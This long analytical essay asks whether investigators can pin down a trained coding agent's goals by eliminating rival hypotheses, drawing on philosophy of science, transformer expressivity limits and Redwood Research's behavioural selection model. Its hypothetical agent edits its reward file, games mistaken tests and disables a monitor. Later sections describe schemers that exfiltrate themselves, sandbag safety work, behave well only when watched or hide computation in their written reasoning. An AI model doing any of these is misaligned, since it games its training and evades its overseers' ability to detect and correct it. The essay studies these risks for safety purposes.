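Each of the three men took for granted something that the right answer denied, so a longer list built on the same assumption would still have left that answer out. Darwin assumed that a parent's organ produces the child's organ. If he had listed every way this might happen and ruled out all but one, the remaining hypothesis would still have been false.

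In *Presume It Not*, Novick and Scholl re-examine this period and argue that biologists have long known the danger of inferring that the best explanation they have is true. If so, biologists could protect themselves by withholding belief, and the company could sensibly do the same. But it still wouldn't know which hypothesis, if any, was missing.

### A complete list inside an incomplete theory

This argument doesn't seem to apply to Norton's best example, because Ehrenfest and Poincaré ruled out even the alternatives that nobody had imagined. John Earman, another philosopher of science, also thinks that careful surveys of the possibilities can make it unlikely that a serious one is missing.

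Marshall's seminar handout on the chapter, *Stanford* (2021), summarises Stanford's answer to both. Even if the range of options is complete, it is complete only given some background theory, and scientists may have failed to conceive of serious alternatives to that theory. For black-body radiation the background theory was statistical mechanics, so the sceptic asks how physicists ruled out its rivals, including the ones they never thought of.

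The old assumption that all fundamental processes obey Hamilton's equations is an example of what Stanford fears. It allowed an infinite and mathematically precise range of theories, but that range did not include the true one.

Still, some background theories are easier to doubt than others. Anyone who doubts a premise that assumes little has to suppose that the world is drastically odd in some way, as Jeans found. Stanford's answer seems strongest where the background theory is both new and restrictive, as the premise behind the company's list is.

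### Do past failures predict future ones?

Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 2008 that Stanford's evidence is about individual scientists, whereas science is the work of many people over a long time. Ruhmkorff takes up their objection. Few people worked on heredity in Darwin's day, and their successors corrected all the oversights Stanford describes fairly quickly. In another seminar handout, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* (2022), Konstantinou adds that blind peer review, specialisation and the fast spread of information have made science more reliable since then.

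Stanford draws the opposite lesson from modern institutions. He thinks they have become more conservative and give researchers less freedom to develop alternatives. He also suspects that the range of serious alternatives in these fields has no definite boundary. If so, no finite search would cover it.

If Forber and Godfrey-Smith are right, elimination is worth doing even when the surviving hypothesis is false, since later researchers learn something about the range of options from each failure. This is encouraging when researchers have a century, as in genetics, but it helps much less with an agent that a company wants to release next month, because its investigators must rely on the list they have by then.

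Ruhmkorff accepts, for the sake of argument, that individual scientists are bad at noticing serious alternatives, but he points out that this doesn't settle how many alternatives there are. Suppose that scientists in some field have accepted and then rejected three theories, each time in favor of one that nobody had previously conceived, and that they now accept a fourth. If there were only ever four serious theories and one of them is true, it must be the fourth. If there were forty, 37 are still in contention. The historical record would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it which case the field is in.

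He adds that Stanford's sample is biased. Successive theories of one phenomenon can't all be true, so today's biologists were bound to regard every theory of heredity except the latest as false. Nobody can add successes to balance the sample, because counting a current theory as a success requires already knowing that it has no serious unconceived rival.

This seems to me—and to judge from his conclusion, to Ruhmkorff—

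a good reason to doubt Stanford's induction, but no reason to trust a surviving hypothesis. Ruhmkorff says that full belief in the survivor still needs some justification for thinking that serious unconceived rivals are unlikely, and that defenders of science have yet to provide it. The company is in the same position with line 1. It can reject Stanford's history entirely and still owe an argument for its list.

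Magnus has a higher opinion of the historical argument, as long as it isn't applied to all of science at once. Unlike the familiar argument that past theories turned out to be false, it generalises about scientists rather than theories. Replying that today's theories are better tested therefore doesn't answer Stanford, who claims that today's scientists are no better than their predecessors at thinking of alternatives. Magnus offers a reason to expect this. Researchers make progress by working within a shared framework, and stopping to survey every other possibility would be counterproductive.

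But Magnus thinks Stanford overreaches by extending the doubt to virtually all fundamental theories. In 1785 no observation could have favoured Newton's mechanics over special relativity, but that doesn't mean the evidence supported them equally, because by the standards of the time relativity would have been an idle sceptical fantasy. Whether a rival is serious depends on what people already know. Magnus concludes that each elimination needs its own assessment. He also doubts that anyone could work out a useful general failure rate, because the obstacles to a complete list vary so much from field to field.

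Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023), in *Conceiving the Inconceivable*, use the same historical example to distinguish alternatives that scientists could have conceived from those they could not. Newton's contemporaries lacked the nineteenth-century notion of an inertial system, Fizeau's measurements of light in moving water, and the critique of concepts that Einstein took from Hume and Mach. In their view, Stanford's argument applies only to periods when scientists could have conceived the later theory but did not.

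That may excuse Newton, but elimination goes just as wrong when the truth it leaves out was inconceivable. The distinction is more useful for deciding what to do about a list that may be incomplete. The company's investigators already had the words to describe apparent success, so another colleague or another week might have been enough to add it. If the agent's behaviour follows a pattern for which people have no concept, more people and more time may not help.

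### When a long search finds no rival

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) argue in *The No Alternatives Argument* that when scientists have searched long and hard for an alternative to a hypothesis and found none, their failure is evidence that few alternatives exist. If there were many, the scientists would probably have found one. The fewer there are, the better the chance that the hypothesis is right.

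The formal version has four parts. T is the claim that H agrees with all past and future observations, which is weaker than the claim that H is true but suits a goal hypothesis well, since its job is to predict behaviour. F is the fact that nobody has found an alternative that satisfies the same theoretical constraints, fits the existing data and makes distinguishable predictions about certain future experiments. Y is the unknown number of such alternatives, and D is the difficulty of finding them. The argument then makes five assumptions:

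- If we knew Y, learning F would tell us nothing more about T.
- D and Y are independent.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make T more likely.
- For at least two values of Y that we consider possible, the smaller makes T more likely and, at some level of difficulty that could be the actual one, makes F more likely too.

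It follows that P(T|F) > P(T), so the failed search supports H. To see why, let *y*ᵢ be the probability that there are *i* alternatives and *d*ⱼ the probability that the difficulty is *j*. Let *t*ᵢ be the probability of T given *i* alternatives, and *f*ᵢⱼ the probability of F given *i* alternatives and difficulty *j*. Then

P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ *d*ⱼ *y*ᵢ *y*ₖ (*t*ᵢ − *t*ₖ)(*f*ᵢⱼ − *f*ₖⱼ), summed over all *i*, *j* and *k*.

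Both brackets are at least zero if *i* is smaller than *k* and at most zero if *i* is larger, so every product is at least zero. Some products are positive because of the last assumption. The result holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as she isn't certain that there are.

The theorem does not determine how large the support is. In an invented example, the number of rivals is equally likely to be small or large, and the search is equally likely to be easy or hard. H has a 50% chance of being right if there are few rivals and a 5% chance if there are many, so its overall chance is 27.5%.

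| Chance that the search finds nothing | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Easy search | 80% | 20% |
| Hard search | 95% | 90% |

If the scientists know that the search was easy, its failure raises the chance that H is right from 27.5% to 41%. If they know it was hard, the chance rises only to about 28%. If they don't know which it was, the chance that H is right rises to about 33%, and the chance that the search was hard rises from 50% to about 65%. Dawid and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a failed search may be better evidence that the problem is too difficult for current science than that H is right.

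They suggest, without working it out formally, that scientists could estimate how many rivals a theory has from the track record of similar theories. If theories from the same research programme have often made correct predictions, there were probably few alternatives to them, and there may be few alternatives to the next one.

*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) shows that the proof doesn't need to assume that D and Y are independent. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof begs the question against empiricists, since it can persuade only people who already accept that facts outside a theory's subject matter can confirm the theory. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, argued that such arguments are more reliable the more closely they resemble ordinary confirmation by evidence.

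For the coding agent, the argument fails earlier, because F is false. People who look for goals that fit a training record find them easily. Kokotajlo stated his third maze goal in one sentence, and the goal of apparent success also fits the three trials. The argument could begin only after people had searched seriously for goals that fit all of that evidence and found only proxies. Even then, an afternoon's search by a few colleagues would give it little support.

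The company might do better with a broader hypothesis. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that only a Higgs mechanism could explain their data, although they didn't particularly trust any specific model of it. Similarly, investigators might find no alternative to "some goal that went along with reward in training". But this is the broad reading of "proxies", which predicts almost nothing.

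### A trained network compared with heredity

If Magnus is right that each case needs its own assessment, it matters how closely a trained system resembles the cases in which elimination failed. In some ways it is very like heredity in Darwin's time. Investigators see a system's behaviour and have to infer what produces it, as Darwin saw family resemblances and had to infer a mechanism. The theory of how training produces goals is young, so a large community has had little time to correct oversights. Its vocabulary comes largely from talk about people and organisations, which may bring in assumptions that are false of networks.

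Darwin couldn't grow the same child twice with one factor changed, but developers can retrain a network from the same starting point with different tests or a different scoring procedure. They can also put copies of the finished agent into thousands of situations. This lets them test the list itself, up to a point. For example, the proxy hypothesis predicts that the agent will be clumsy at jobs without a test suite. If copies given such jobs are as skilful as ever, all four goals have failed and line 1 must be false. The investigators would know this even if nobody had yet thought of apparent success as a possible goal. If the proxy hypothesis passes, however, they learn only that no trial has yet exposed a gap in the list.

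Developers can also train a known goal into a system and see whether investigators who haven't been told about it put it on their list. The developers know the right answer without relying on the current theory. History can't provide such cases, as Ruhmkorff's complaint about the missing successes shows. Success with planted goals may not carry over to goals that nobody planted.

The biologists had an easier task in one respect, because heredity worked the same way for Weismann as for Darwin, so what one generation learned about the possible explanations remained useful to the next. AI developers keep changing their networks and training methods, and each change may make new goals possible. A list of goals that was complete for last year's agent can be incomplete for this year's, unless the way networks are built or trained, or what they are able to learn, limits the goals that any of them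 could have.

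## What a network's architecture can rule out

A network's *architecture* is the fixed plan of its parts: how many there are, how they connect and what arithmetic each one does. Training changes only the numbers inside this plan, so the architecture determines the set of functions, or rules for turning inputs into outputs, that the network could compute, whatever its developers train it on. Investigators who know the architecture can take as their general premise that the network computes one of these functions. This premise is true by construction, and it requires no theory of how training produces goals. Stanford's objection doesn't apply to it because the set includes possibilities that nobody has thought of.

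### A unit with ten inputs

The argument works best on a linear threshold unit, an old and very simple model of a nerve cell. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose such a unit controls whether the coding agent stops to ask a human for help, and its inputs are ten yes/no facts about the job. Ten facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. A policy gives a yes or no answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible policies, a number with 309 digits.

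With only two inputs, there are four situations and 16 policies, and a threshold unit can compute 14 of them, according to *Polynomial threshold functions, hyperplane arrangements, and random tensors* (2018). The missing two are "yes if exactly one input is yes" and its opposite. Let the inputs be "the test requires a sorted list" and "the specification requires a sorted list". An agent that asks for help whenever test and specification conflict needs the first of the missing policies. To compute it, the unit would need weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t* such that

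- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, so that it asks when only one of them requires sorting;
- 0 ≤ *t* and *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, so that it doesn't ask when they agree.

The first line gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* > *t*, which contradicts the second line. No amount of training can give the unit this policy, but a developer could make it easy by supplying "test and specification conflict" as a separate input.

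For *n* inputs, the same work gives 2 to the power *n*² as an upper limit on the number of policies, which is 2¹⁰⁰ for ten inputs. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, sets out a sharper limit from the 1960s:

2 × [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, *n*)],

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* things out of *m*. For ten inputs, this comes to a little over 2⁷⁹. Either way, the architecture excludes almost all of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies before anyone has observed the unit.

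Observation can then identify which policy on the list the unit has. Every policy on the list has a smallest set of situations in which its answers distinguish it from all the others. Martin Anthony proved that the average size of this set is between *n* + 1 and 2*n*, and Xie shows that it approaches 2*n* as *n* grows. With ten inputs, the average policy therefore needs between 11 and 20 situations out of 1,024. The right situations depend on the policy, so investigators can't pick them in advance, but they can guess a policy and check the unit's answers in the situations that would single it out. If all the answers match, the investigators have ruled out every other policy the unit could have had, much as Ehrenfest and Poincaré ruled out weightings that nobody had imagined.

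Without the restriction, we can infer far less from the data. Suppose that a network could compute any of the 2¹⁰²⁴ policies and that training has fixed its answers in 900 situations. The other 124 situations leave 2¹²⁴ possible policies, more than the threshold unit could compute in total. In each of those situations, exactly half of the remaining policies give "yes". The training process may still favour some of these policies, but the architecture gives no reason to expect one answer over the other.

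### One pass through a transformer

Coding agents run on large language models, which use an architecture called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then processes each token's list. The model produces the next token from the last layer's output. One pass through the layers, called a *forward pass*, can do many computations in parallel, but only a limited number of steps in which each depends on the result of the one before.

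Computer scientists make this precise with circuits, networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates whose depth stays constant and whose size grows only polynomially as the input grows. A majority gate is a threshold unit with equal weights. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows as the logarithm of the input length. A fixed number of layers of threshold units can therefore compute whatever such a transformer computes in one pass.

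Later results mostly strengthen the limit. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond practical use. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if precision stays constant and the network rounds after every operation, it can be simulated by circuits without majority gates, which can't tell whether most of their inputs are "yes". The paper does not settle whether the TC⁰ limit holds under its rounding rule for some floating-point formats. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) report in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that essentially all known results for transformers without written intermediate steps put them inside TC⁰.

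How much this excludes depends on whether TC⁰ is smaller than PTIME, the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers believe it is, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, some problems in PTIME require more serial steps than a single pass can perform. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing a series of actions when each one affects what happens next, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within one pass.

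The theorems also concern inputs that can grow without limit, whereas the company's network has a maximum input length. For bounded inputs, a giant lookup table could in principle give any set of answers at a modest depth. The investigators would therefore need a depth figure for their own network. To get one, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one piece of readable text and the next, which they call *opaque serial depth*. Wide layers add little to it, because a network can add *n* numbers in pairs in log₂ *n* rounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

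Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rough formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and *S* tokens of text:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17), with both logarithms rounded up.

A network with 60 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920 when it processes 131,072 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60. No open-source model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 on this measure.

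A few thousand steps may still be enough for a good deal of thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how long a task OpenAI's Astra model can complete half the time without writing anything down first, measured by how long the task takes a person. The rough estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. It is shaky because Astra did too well on many of the available tasks. The post therefore adds ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumes that Astra fails them all, an assumption one commenter found unreasonable. Without the imaginary tasks, the same calculation gives 2.5 hours, with an enormous margin of error.

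### What written steps make possible

Language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each pass through the network can read what earlier passes wrote, so a result from the last layer can return to the first layer as text. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning runs 10,000 passes in sequence. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the formal results, which apply to idealised transformers with logarithmic precision and assume different kinds of attention.

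| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that takes more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer program can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records one of the machine's steps, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To take the next step, the transformer adds up the past movements to find the machine's current position, looks for the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol it wrote then. A shallow network can do each of these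 operations. The text serves as the memory, and the number of steps is limited only by how much the transformer may write.

The limit on depth therefore hardly matters for the coding agent as a whole. Given enough room to write, the agent could carry out any policy that an efficient program could, if its weights were set the right way. So the investigators can't rule out a long-term goal by arguing that its network is too shallow to plan.

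They might argue instead that if it did make long plans, some of the planning would have to pass through the text, where they could read it. This would support line 4 of their argument, which otherwise depends on a single trial. But it assumes the text means what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a transformer can in theory hide computation undetectably in its written steps, and they expect that training a model to do so would eventually succeed. Even text with no content can help a network compute. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that blank filler tokens expand what a shallow transformer can do, although they widen the computation without making it deeper.

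### Knowing which architecture it is

If the premise follows from a network's architecture, investigators can trust it only as far as they know that architecture. Several newer designs let a model carry out long chains of steps without writing them down. A *looped transformer* sends its data through the same block of layers several times, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a network that also passes its internal state from each token to the next, so an unwritten chain can run the length of the whole text. The paper reports that this network outperforms ordinary transformers, which gives developers a reason to adopt the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can store internal states in permanent memory and work on them again later, the network alone sets no limit on depth.

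People outside a company may not know which design it uses. In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible and would share details later. Sheffield and colleagues quote him as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka cautioned that the reports might have misdescribed the method, and that looping adds hidden computation just as extra ordinary layers do. An outside investigator who relied on Astra's limited depth was therefore relying on Pachocki's word.

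Even when a model's design is public, someone has to judge what counts as readable before calculating its opaque depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if people can't interpret what passes between the rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

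The investigators also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Sheffield and colleagues exclude any computer that a model operates through tools, which is sensible for measuring the model. But the company's agent writes and runs software, so a limit on its network doesn't limit what the agent can do. If the network can't solve a planning problem in one pass, the agent can write a short program that solves it.

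### Excluding functions and excluding goals

Even if the investigators know the design exactly, the architecture gives them a list of functions, while line 1 requires a list of goals. Ruling out a great many functions may not rule out any goals. *The capacity of feedforward neural networks* (2019) defines an architecture's capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions it can compute. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, so its capacity is at most 16 billion bits. Specifying an arbitrary policy that gives a yes/no answer to each combination of 40 yes/no inputs takes 2⁴⁰ bits, or about 1.1 trillion. The network can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of these policies, but nearly all of those it can't compute are patternless lists of answers that serve no goal anyone would name.

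A system can also pursue a goal imperfectly, so an architecture rules out a goal only if it rules out every recognisable attempt at it. The threshold unit can't ask for help in exactly the cases where test and specification conflict. But it can ask whenever at least one of them requires sorting, which is right in three of the four situations, and an investigator could fairly describe that as an imperfect attempt to catch conflicts. Similarly, a chess program's moves are plainly aimed at winning, even though no chess program computes perfect play.

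An architecture most clearly rules out goals that depend on information the system can't get. An agent that keeps nothing from one job to the next can't sabotage exactly every third job, unless it can leave itself a note in the company's files. A transformer that had to act without first writing out its reasoning also couldn't pursue a goal that required solving a long planning problem before each word. Few, if any, of the goals on the company's list seem to be like this. Editing a reward file, satisfying a bad test and switching off a monitor mainly require recognising a situation and taking a familiar kind of action. The intended goal probably requires more computation than the others, because the system has to understand what the developers meant, so an architecture too weak for the unwanted goals would most likely be too weak for the job as well.

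Long plans take many serial steps, but a system can follow the results of planning without repeating those steps, which further weakens the case for excluding a long-term goal. Training might leave the agent with a rule such as "comply unless nobody is watching and nobody could trace the act". Once the network recognises those two conditions, the rule is a simple "and", which one threshold unit can compute. If the long-term goal were stored in the weights, it would also be present at the start of every job, even if the agent remembered nothing of earlier ones.

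For the threshold unit, the architectural premise is weak enough to satisfy Norton, yet it still lets the evidence exclude a lot, because the investigators care about the policy itself and can test it completely. For the coding agent, the premise also assumes little, but it leaves open all four listed goals, the goal of appearing to succeed, and any others nobody has listed.

### Designs with a written objective

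Developers could instead build the goal in as a separate part. The best-known proposal is in Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, written when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In his design, a world model predicts the outcome of a possible series of actions, a cost module scores that outcome, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. One part of the cost module is hard-wired, so training can't alter it. LeCun later called this approach objective-driven AI, and he argues that hard-wired objectives could also serve as guardrails.

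An architecture like this may still not supply what line 1 lacks. The investigators could open the cost module, read the objective and replace their list of four goals with a single entry, but training shapes most of the other parts. The cost module scores predictions expressed in a learned representation. If that representation doesn't distinguish a correct program from one that merely passes its tests, no cost computed from it can either. LeCun's cost module also has a trainable part, the critic, which estimates future costs beyond the point where the search stops. If passing tests always led to low costs during training, the critic may come to assign low cost to passing tests in itself, which would reintroduce the learned proxy. His design also allows the actor to learn quick reactions that bypass the search.

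The written objective would then resemble the mission statement in Kokotajlo's comparison. Reading it does not show what the behaviour is aimed at unless the learned parts represent the world accurately enough.

Working systems of this kind are still far less capable than a coding agent. In 2025, Meta researchers used V-JEPA 2, a model trained mainly on video, to plan the movements of a robot arm. They gave it a picture of the desired result, and it chose the movements whose predicted outcome was closest to that picture. Anyone can read that objective, but it compares learned encodings of the outcome and the picture, so what counts as close depends on what the model learned to encode.

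The premise that such a system's behaviour aims at its written objective would exclude every rival goal at once. Because it excludes so much, it is much less secure than the premise that the system computes some function its design allows. Investigators could still check the first premise in pieces, by comparing the world model's predictions with what actually happens and the critic's estimates with the costs that follow. They can't do this so directly in a network whose parts have no assigned jobs. But such checks cover only the situations they sample, and what the learned parts do elsewhere depends on how the developers trained them.

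## What the training process can rule out

Developers can train two copies of the same network into agents with different goals, so anyone inferring an agent's goal has to consider how it was trained. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produces high-scoring behaviour, so a goal that regularly led to low scores should have lost its influence by the end of training. The company's investigators could then work out which goals would have scored well and leave the rest off their list before running any trials. The *behavioural selection model*, which Redwood Research uses to predict the motives of AI systems, turns this idea into a procedure.

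### From a motive to its score

In this model, a trained system is a collection of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence the system's actions. A cleaning robot might have one that makes it reach for trash whenever trash appears near the centre of its view. A pattern's influence is the degree to which the system's actions depend on it. Investigators could in principle measure this by disabling the pattern, for example by setting some of the network's numbers to zero, and recording how much the probabilities of the system's actions change. A pattern gains influence by selection when training rewards the actions it makes more likely.

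A *motive* for some result X is a pattern that favours whichever actions the system expects to lead to X. To predict how well a motive will do, an investigator draws a causal graph of the training process, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose that the company rewards its coding agent for a grade that another AI model gives the finished code, as well as for passing tests. The main chain is then:

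the agent's actions → tests passed and the grade → reward → influence after release → long-term effects on the world

The investigator works out what a candidate motive would make the agent do, then follows the arrows to see how much those actions would increase the motive's influence after release. That increase is the motive's *fitness*. An agent that cares only about passing the correct tests does fairly well, but one that also satisfies the mistaken tests and flatters the grader earns more reward, so its motives are fitter.

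Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. For example, an agent might want a high number in the log file where the developers keep a copy of each reward. If it can edit the log, it will do that and neglect the tests, and training won't strengthen the motive, because training uses the original number. If it can't edit the log, it has to earn real reward to raise the number, and training strengthens the motive each time. So an investigator can't rule out this goal without knowing what the agent could do at each stage of its training.

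In general, the model predicts that a motive gains influence if it aims at something that correlates with being selected and still does when the agent tries to increase it.

### Motives that can earn the top score

In this graph, three families of motive can reach the highest fitness. *Fitness-seekers* pursue influence after release, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* pursue something later in the chain than influence, so they seek influence as a means. *Kludges* are bundles of aims from further back in the chain, combined in proportions that happen to produce top-scoring behaviour.

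"Reward" on the company's list covers only some of the fitness-seekers. Redwood Research distinguishes an agent that wants the total reward for its current task from one that wants the *return* on its current action. Return is the quantity that basic reinforcement-learning algorithms use to decide how much to strengthen an action. At step *t* it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a shortcut earns 5 now but costs 6 ten steps later. The loss counts for only 6 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.1, so an agent that wants return takes the shortcut even though it lowers the task's total by 1. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of a task, and in that case the two agents behave identically in training. They could still differ in how dangerous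 they are, since an agent that cares only about its current action would find it nearly impossible to take over the world with that one action.

The company's second trial, the one with the reward file, can't rule out an *influence-seeker*, an agent that wants influence for its own sake. Redwood Research calls this kind of trial an honest test, in which the developers truthfully offer an agent control over its own reward and watch what it does. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it expects them to retrain it afterwards, but an influence-seeker should decline, because it would lose its place in the released system if it were retrained. An influence-seeker also has a reason to satisfy the bad test, if training reinforces passing tests, and little reason to interfere with the monitoring of later models. It could therefore produce all three of the company's results, just as an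 agent that wants to look successful could.

Almost any long-term goal could make an agent try to score well in training, since being released would help it achieve that goal. But such agents, called schemers, may score somewhat below the maximum. A schemer might try to copy itself out of the company's computers, do deliberately poor work on safety research, or give itself away by acting on a staged opportunity that it mistakes for a real one. It also has to reason that it should pursue reward only while this serves its long-term goal. If training never requires that reasoning, the reasoning may disappear, and the agent would become a fitness-seeker.

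Kludges can include habits and rules as well as goals, and they cope badly with new situations. When developers introduce an unfamiliar kind of task, a kludge may have no part that suits it, whereas a fitness-seeker or a schemer can work out what will score well. Varied training should therefore shift influence away from kludges. They have a better chance if a company uses only a few kinds of scoring, because one aim for each kind would be enough to score well.

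### Which part is logic

Written as a demonstrative induction, the argument runs:

1. Training leaves a system's behaviour under the control of the motives with the highest fitness.
2. In this agent's training, fitness came from reward, and reward came from the tests and the grade.
3. Therefore the agent's motives are among those that would have earned the most reward from the tests and the grade.

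Sorting the possible motives into kinds is a separate step. Any aim that correlates with selection must be selection itself, a cause of it, an effect of it, or something linked to it in another way. These categories cover every such aim only because the last one is a catch-all for whatever the first three leave out.

| How the aim relates to selection | Examples for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Selection itself, or a close cause | Influence after release, reward, return on the current action |
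| A more distant cause | Passing every test, pleasing the grader |
| An effect | Long-term power, and whatever the agent would use it for |
| Another link | A high number in the log file |
| No link | A goal whose pursuit never affected the agent's score |

Line 1 is the only basis for excluding aims that have no link to selection, and it is an empirical claim. The three families aren't logically exhaustive either, since an aim linked to selection in some other way might score just as well as the aims in those families.

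Drawing the graph can still help investigators find goals they missed. The company's investigators never thought of apparent success, but anyone who draws the grader has to ask what raises the grade, and "looking good to the grader" is an obvious answer. Drawing the graph can't help in the same way when a source of reward is missing from it.

### Motives the three families leave out

A *wireheader* wants some activity in its own network that accompanied reward during training, much as a person might want the feeling of happiness. This activity neither causes selection nor results from it. A wireheader mostly behaves like a fitness-seeker, but it would accept an offer to have the activity without doing the work.

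Developers can also deliberately tie an aim to reward. Suppose a company wants an agent to advance its research over many years. It can't wait that long to score each action, so it rewards steps its reviewers judge promising, and the agent comes to want the long-term progress itself. That progress arrives too late to cause the reward, but the two are correlated because the reviewers designed the reward to track progress.

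Omitting the intended goal is more worrying, and line 1 rules it out too hastily. If an agent can sometimes score higher by disobeying its instructions, obedience doesn't have the highest fitness, so the company could dismiss the intended goal whenever its scoring had a flaw. But many current models probably finish training without using some forms of cheating that would have scored higher, because they never tried them and training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. In the full behavioural selection model, fitness is therefore one consideration, weighed against the tendencies a system had for other reasons.

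That makes the model more believable but less useful for elimination, because low fitness now makes a goal less likely without ruling it out. Hardly anyone would reject the premise that training favours fitter motives, but it doesn't entail any list of candidate goals.

Line 2 also has problems, because developers test a system after training it and train it again if they dislike the results. Retraining replaces an agent that wants reward and fails a test, so wanting reward no longer has the highest fitness. Redwood Research warns that developers who keep training away visible reward-seeking may end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer, both of which have reason to behave well during tests. A correct graph for the company's agent must include any tests whose results the company used to decide what to train or release.

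The order of events may also matter. If developers catch and penalise an agent's crude cheat early in training, the agent may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Two training runs with the same scoring could then produce different motives, and no graph of a typical task would show why.

Training can also change an agent's beliefs without changing its goal. Suppose an agent has the intended goal but loses reward whenever it refuses to make a program fit a mistaken test. It might come to believe that its developers want programs that pass every test. In the company's first trial, it would make its program fit the bad test, and the investigators would wrongly rule out the intended goal. They could catch the mistake with a further trial in which they convince the agent that its developers don't want programs made to fit mistaken tests.

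A system might also change its aims after training, by reflection or through something like culture. If thousands of copies of an agent read and write the same store of notes, the notes that spread most easily will influence what the copies do, whether or not training would have favoured them. Much of what people want comes from culture rather than biological evolution, and the same could become true of AI systems that keep long memories. Later, companies may use large numbers of AI workers to design the motives of new systems in detail, and a model based on trial and reward might then be of little use for predicting the result.

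### A definition that fits any behaviour

The model's list is complete because its definition of "motive" is very broad. Even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket" counts as a motive, and a motive may apply in only one situation. Any behaviour then fits the definition, because we can note what the system does in each situation and credit it with a motive to do exactly that. Economists can do the same with utility functions by giving the value 1 to whatever a person does and 0 to everything else.

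The ten-input threshold unit faces 1,024 possible situations. We could describe any policy for it as a kludge of 1,024 tiny motives, one for each situation. This description fits all 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, including the vast majority that no such unit can compute, so "the unit's policy is a kludge" would be true whatever the unit did.

The breadth of the kludge hypothesis lets investigators describe goals, rules and habits in one vocabulary, even within one system. But if the company's investigators relied on that breadth to support line 1 of their argument, no possible trial could rule out "learned proxies", which would therefore predict nothing. To get predictions from the hypothesis, they have to limit it, perhaps to a few aims that each cover many situations. They then need evidence that the agent's motives fall within that limit.

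### A list compiled from opinions

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, arrived at its list differently. *What goals will AIs have?*, a post from March 2025, collects hypotheses about the fictional Agent-3 and gives considerations for and against each. Several entries end with a guess at who might champion the view, such as "Paul Christiano? Jan Leike?" under the hypothesis about reward, and in the comments the post's author hopes to recruit researchers to endorse the hypotheses officially. Consulting specialists in this way is a good way to avoid leaving out a view they already hold, but it gives no reason to think they have thought of everything, and the post doesn't claim that they have.

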